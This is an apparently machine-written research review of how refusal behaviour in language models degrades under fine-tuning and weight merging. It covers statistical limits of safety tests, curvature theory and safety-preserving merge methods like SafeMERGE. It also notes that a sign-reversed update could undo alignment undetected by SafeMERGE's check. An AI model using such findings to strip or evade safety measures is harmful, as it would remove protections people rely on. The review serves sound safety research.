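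In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions. The model then often answered safety questions with a single character, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The version that did best on the science questions had a measured harm rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original model.

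The choice of prompts can reverse the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, and the resulting model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Averaging several tests can hide such differences. In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026), an adjustment called SigMerge raised the average of four safety scores for Llama-3.2-3B merges under all seven merging methods, but under six of them it lowered the score on DAN, a test that uses jailbreak prompts.

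### What a test of an interpolant needs

The most important requirement is to run the same test on both endpoints and on the model they started from. If the endpoints are unsafe, fine-tuning may be the cause, and if the starting model was already easy to attack, the merged model may have inherited that weakness. Kozodoi and colleagues' low refusal rates are hard to interpret because they lack these controls. Testing a model known to comply with harmful requests also helps, because it shows whether the test can detect harm at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this a positive control and argues that a clean result means little without one. The uncensored models served as positive controls in Ma and colleagues' experiments with fixed requests.

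The test should record results for each prompt, because models with the same refusal rate can refuse different requests. Suppose two fine-tuned models each refuse 360 of 400 harmful requests, and the model made by averaging their weights also refuses 360. The averaged model could still be answering 20 requests that both original models refused, and refusing 20 that both answered. The number of requests that both original models refuse but the averaged model answers is the most direct measure of whether shared refusal survives averaging.

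The label on a single reply can vary by chance, so each model should answer each prompt several times. On Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the most common label among 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts. In a set of 400 prompts, that leaves about 30 mismatches. With three replies, agreement rose to 95%. Recording the refusal margin as well would show whether refusal had weakened before any reply changed.

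Testing one coefficient isn't enough, because behaviour changed sharply near an endpoint in some of the earlier experiments and near the midpoint in others. A sweep should therefore cover both regions, and any range where a developer plans to extrapolate.

The prompts should include harmful requests in plain and disguised form, and harmless requests that resemble them. Some should come from the specialist model's field, because narrow misbehaviour can outlast broad misbehaviour in a merge. If the full set is too large for a compute-intensive attack, a random sample is more reliable than the first part of the list. Ma and colleagues started from the top of their list, which exaggerated the difference in results between attacked and fixed requests.

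Every safety score should also be paired with a capability score, since a damaged model may fail to refuse or fail to help for reasons unrelated to safety. Qwen's merge with the uncensored model at λ = 0.6 solved 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, so general damage probably doesn't explain its higher attack success rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies to the safety prompts, which would detect a model that does well on its own task but writes nonsense elsewhere.

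Finally, one pair of endpoints is weak evidence about a training recipe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five copies of Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the copies' rate of compliance with harmful requests ranged from 73% to 82%. Repeating the fine-tuning and the merge with several seeds would show how much the result varies by chance.

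### What zero failures in 400 requests means

Suppose an interpolant refuses all 400 requests in a test. If its true failure rate on requests like these is p, and the results are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075.

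A perfect score therefore still allows a true failure rate as high as about 0.75%, or one request in 134, which would mean about 7,500 failures on a service that receives a million such requests. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of test requests, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no failures.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting a limit on one model's. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test with 400 requests per model would detect the difference only 18.7% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 requests per model. For a much larger difference, such as an endpoint that fails 10% of the time and a merge that fails 20%, 400 requests per model are plenty.

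Test sets often contain many variations on the same request, so they provide less information than the same number of independent requests would. If n requests come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of requests is roughly n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 400 requests are equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.75% to roughly 1.4%.

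Choosing the best of several merges also weakens the guarantee. If nine merges each had a true failure rate of 0.75%, each would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their results were independent, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one scored perfectly. The actual chance would be lower because merges with similar coefficients behave alike, but a developer who picks a coefficient this way should still test the chosen model again on new requests.

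The limit also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Attack 1 failed on all 50 requests that Ma and colleagues tried on the original Gemma-2-9B, which gives an upper limit of 5.8% on its success rate. Attack 2 succeeded on 64% of the same requests.

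## Where safety sits in the weights, and merging methods built on it

The interpolation gap comes from curvature, so averaging would be riskier for refusal than for other behaviour if the refusal margin curved more sharply than other outputs along the line between the models. Several research teams have studied the related question of which weights refusal depends on, and the merging method SafeMERGE relies on one answer.

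### A few sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space and that ordinary fine-tuning drifts into them. They define alignment loss as the fall in the log probability that a model gives to ideal replies, such as refusals of harmful requests. If the original model already behaves ideally, a small change d in its weights causes an alignment loss of about

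½dᵀFd.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Each entry is the average product of the log probability's slopes with respect to two weights. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the alignment loss curves in that direction.

If only a few eigenvalues are large, a random change to billions of weights would almost entirely miss the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call this false reassurance, because fine-tuning isn't random. Their argument needs three conditions:

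- Low-rank sensitivity: F has a few large eigenvalues, and the others add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: the first step of fine-tuning hardly moves the weights in the sensitive directions.
- Curvature coupling: the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training into the sensitive directions.

Let g be the slope of the fine-tuning loss at the start. If training moves the weights steadily downhill, their change after time t is

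−tg + ½t²(∇g)g + terms of order t³,

where (∇g)g describes how the slope changes along the path. Initial orthogonality makes the first term negligible in the sensitive directions. Curvature coupling makes the second term at least ½γt² there, where γ is the strength of the coupling and the movement is weighted by F. Alignment loss is half the square of this movement, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16, which could look like a sudden failure after a quiet start.

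The published proof doesn't fully establish this law. The formula ½dᵀFd has an error of cubic order in d, and therefore of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. A more careful expansion might repair the proof.

Springer and colleagues measured only part of what the theory describes. They estimated F from 100 safe replies and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. However, an estimate built from 100 slopes has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration is automatic. They also calculated dᵀFd for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. When they trained all the weights, this score was mostly higher for the datasets that made models more harmful, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. They did not measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding to calculate, or check that alignment loss grows with t⁴.

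They describe the loss of alignment as inevitable when the three conditions hold, but fine-tuning doesn't always cause that loss. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 before LoRA training on school mathematics, and 1.10 after.

### What sharp curvature implies for averaging

Springer and colleagues did not study merging, but we can infer from their formula how it affects alignment loss. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same aligned model, changing its weights by a and b. Averaging the two fine-tuned models gives a change of ½(a + b) from the original. F has no negative eigenvalues, so the formula's alignment loss, ½dᵀFd, is a convex function of the weight change d. The averaged model's loss is therefore at most the average of the two fine-tuned models' losses.

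For example, if both developers move the weights by 1 in a sensitive direction with an eigenvalue of 2, each model has an alignment loss of 1, and so does the midpoint. If they move by 1 and −1, the midpoint has no loss. Averaging one fine-tuned model equally with the original halves its movement and quarters its loss, which fits Farn and colleagues' success in restoring refusal this way. Extrapolation is much riskier. If both movements are 1, adding both task vectors at full strength moves the weights by 2 and gives a loss of 4.

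Where the formula is accurate, sharp curvature makes extrapolation more dangerous but does not make interpolation worse than its endpoints. The formula may be inaccurate at the midpoint between two models that have each had long fine-tuning runs.

Sharp curvature in this sense also doesn't mean a large interpolation gap. F describes the curvature of the loss using the slopes of the log probabilities, whereas the gap depends on the curvature of the logits. Suppose a model chooses between one refusing and one complying token, and its refusal margin is an affine function of a single weight, with slope k. The interpolation gap is zero, but where the probability of refusal is p, F equals p(1 − p)k², which grows without limit as k increases. Large eigenvalues are therefore evidence that small weight changes can disturb refusal, but not that the network is less affine for refusal than for other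 behaviour.

### Late layers

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but disturbs the late layers that turn recognition into refusal. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 refusals, until its attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 0%. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 ordinary instructions then raised the rate to 59.6%, while fine-tuning with LoRA raised it to only 11.0%.

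Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell, from 63.1% to 47.2%. The damage was more specific to safety in Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.5% while MMLU accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%.

Guo and colleagues converted each layer's internal state into logits, as if that layer were the last, to see where refusal failed. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the logits of refusing tokens still rose through the later layers, but those of complying tokens rose further. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Both results suggest that the model still had much of what it needed to refuse. Starting each reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry" also cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. This is weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues found that a similar opening works on a pre-trained model with no safety training.

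The evidence for the late layers in particular is less convincing. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final internal state with the aligned model's restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But a model computes its logits directly from that state, so this result was almost guaranteed.

Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning multiplied the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals by 11.2 in one of the last layer's matrices, compared with 1.2 for answers to science questions. Part of this increase may result from the loss of refusal rather than cause it. Their estimate squares the slope of the log probability of a given refusal, which gives (1 − p)²k² in the two-token example. If the refusal's probability p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this value grows 2,500-fold with k unchanged. The same effect could explain why their safety training had earlier reduced the eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most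 layers. That reduction seems at odds with the idea that aligned models sit in a sharply curved region.

They do compare refusals with science answers, which Springer and colleagues do not. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science answers. Refusals therefore seem to depend on fewer directions, though this may be partly because refusals resemble one another more than science answers do.

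If refusal did depend mainly on the last layer, averaging might be safer. Suppose two models differ only in the last matrix of their last layer. If both prefer the same refusing token, every model interpolated between them does too. This is because the final internal state is affine in that matrix, and the model computes the logits by dividing the state by a positive number, rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. One token's lead over another is therefore an affine function of the differing weights, divided by a positive number, so a lead that is positive in both models is positive everywhere between them. Real fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers as well, so this is only a limiting case.

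### Formulaic refusals

The wording of refusals may also affect how long they last. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts began "I cannot provide information". They suggest that models learn such stock phrases largely separately from the rest of their language. When the researchers trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned the sentence in about 100 steps, roughly as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence.

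They then trained three pre-trained models on either fixed refusals or "natural" ones, which explain why each request is harmful. Afterwards they fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful replies on AdvBench before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% / 74.8% | 28.8% / 58.7% |
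| Mistral-7B | 23.9% / 86.5% | 10.5% / 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% / 79.8% | 35.1% / 60.6% |

Models trained on natural refusals were safer at both stages than those trained on fixed ones, but they still lost much of their safety. In Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 points with natural refusals and 26 points with fixed ones.

Formulaic refusals could have an advantage in merging. If two endpoints have learned the same formula, they refuse in the same words, as the same-word guarantee requires. Natural refusals of the same request are more likely to differ between endpoints, as in the "I" and "Sorry" example. Zhang and colleagues did not test merging, so it's unclear whether this advantage would outweigh the better retention of natural refusals.

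### Are safety directions distinct?

Some methods try to preserve safety by projecting a fine-tuning update, which means keeping or removing its component in certain directions. They usually take these directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base model. Projection works best if the directions affect safety and little else.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and extracted the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on school mathematics and, separately, on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

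Harmful updates were no more concentrated in these directions than mathematics updates were. The directions had an unusually strong effect on both harmful behaviour and mathematics. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the strongest quarter of them gave 21% accuracy in mathematics, against 17% for random directions, and a harmfulness score of 3.29 out of 5, against 3.05. In Llama-2-7B, the directions may have been somewhat specific to safety, because harmfulness was 2.34 against 1.91 for random directions, while accuracy was 24% against 23%.

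Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on mathematics data mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update in these directions. This reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together. They tested layers individually in a small Qwen model and found none where the two effects could be separated.

If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, projection mainly limits how much a model changes, not whether the change is harmful. Their view is compatible with Springer and colleagues' theory, because the directions that refusal is sensitive to could also matter for other skills. It is also compatible with evidence that researchers can switch refusal on or off by adjusting a model's internal state. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that evidence but say it doesn't establish a stable set of directions that affect only safety.

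Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that safety is spread over many of a model's ordinary weights but becomes more concentrated after a change of coordinates. They chose the new coordinates using the model's internal states on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then froze the coefficients that most affected those refusals.

They tested this on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, using a harmfulness score averaged over direct requests and three kinds of attack. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score was 53.8. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0, and freezing 50% to 18.4. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7. Safety may therefore be easier to isolate than Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest, although this method can protect refusal even if the directions it relies on also affect other behaviour.

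Changing coordinates alone has no effect on averaging, because the average is the same model in either set of coordinates. Freezing coefficients does help. If two developers freeze the same ones at the same values, every affine combination of their models keeps those values, because the mixing factors sum to one. The other coefficients still change, however, and could alter what the frozen ones do.

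### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the aligned-minus-base difference to decide which parts of a fine-tuned model to merge. They start with a chat model and train two LoRA adapters for it, one on the developer's task and one on harmful prompts with safe replies. For each weight matrix that the adapters change, the method then works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get V.
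2. Multiply the task update ΔW_task by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. This roughly projects the update onto the directions that alignment changed.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity ρ between ΔW_task and CΔW_task.
4. If ρ is at least a threshold τ, keep the task update. Otherwise replace it with αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

Suppose V = (2, 0), meaning that alignment changed only the first of two weights. Multiplying a task update of (3, 4) by C gives (6, 0). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.6, which is below τ = 0.7, so SafeMERGE averages the task update with the safe update. If the safe update is (1, 0) and α is 0.8, the result is (2.6, 3.2).

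The test can't detect an update that opposes the safety direction, because reversing an update's sign doesn't change its score. An update of (−2, 0) would undo the alignment completely, yet its cosine similarity is 1, so SafeMERGE would leave it alone. Djuhera and colleagues nevertheless interpret a low score as meaning that an update is orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction.

The main experiments merged 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The table shows results from the paper's 2026 revision. Each cell gives the figures for the original, fine-tuned and merged models. GSM8K tests school mathematics, PubMedQA tests question answering about medical research, and DirectHarm is a set of harmful requests.

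| Model, task | Task accuracy | Harmful replies on DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7% / 27.4% / 27.0% | 5.0% / 27.8% / 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2% / 72.6% / 72.2% | 5.0% / 12.5% / 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8% / 78.2% / 78.5% | 11.3% / 28.3% / 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 74.4% / 78.8% / 79.0% | 11.3% / 23.5% / 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4% / 70.1% / 72.9% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 8.2% |
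| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 73.6% / 79.6% / 80.3% | 18.2% / 26.0% / 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6% / 77.0% / 78.4% | 14.2% / 22.1% / 10.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 73.2% / 78.8% / 79.5% | 14.2% / 20.2% / 11.1% |

SafeMERGE reduced harmful replies in all eight cases and lowered task accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Harmful replies on HEx-PHI also fell in every case. Six of the merged models were safer than the original chat model, which is possible because the safe adapter adds new safety training. With that adapter alone, Llama-3.1 gave harmful replies to about 6% of DirectHarm requests.

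SafeMERGE also compared well with SafeLoRA, which projects the low-scoring updates instead of averaging them with safe ones. On Llama-3.1 and GSM8K, 15.1% of replies were harmful with SafeLoRA and 8.8% with SafeMERGE. The comparison with merging the fine-tuned model back into the chat model is less reliable. Djuhera and colleagues cite Farn and colleagues for this method, but their formula adds half the chat model's weights to the full fine-tuned weights. The coefficients sum to 1.5, so this isn't the weighted average that Farn and colleagues tested.

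The choice of matrices seems to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues selected them by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, Llama-3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% for the original model. But this doesn't show that the cosine test finds the unsafe matrices. Merging the same number of randomly chosen matrices would be a useful control. Merging only eight matrices made the models much safer, so much of the benefit may come from the safe adapter itself.

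Djuhera and colleagues did not test jailbreak attacks, which often succeeded against Ma and colleagues' merges. Djuhera and colleagues also chose most of their settings using the test prompts, though a check with held-out data for one model and task gave similar results.

### Why selective merging doesn't restore the identity

SafeMERGE aims to restore the safety a model loses during fine-tuning. It pulls some of the model's weights towards those of a safer model. This may also reduce the interpolation gap, since it moves fewer weights than a full average, but a gap can remain because the network's outputs are still not affine in its weights.

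Averaging only one layer can still change an output on which both endpoints agree. In the two-layer example f = w₂w₁x, the endpoints (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both output 1 at x = 1. Averaging only the first layer and keeping the first endpoint's second layer gives (1.25, 0.5), which outputs 0.625. With the second layer fixed, the output is affine in the first, so 0.625 is exactly the average of the first endpoint's output, 1, and the output of (0.5, 0.5), 0.25. That second model is a hybrid with the second endpoint's first layer and the first endpoint's second layer, and neither developer trained or tested it.

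Projecting updates or freezing coefficients has the same limitation. Both restrict where the weights can move, but the layers still multiply those weights together. Linearised fine-tuning does restore the identity.
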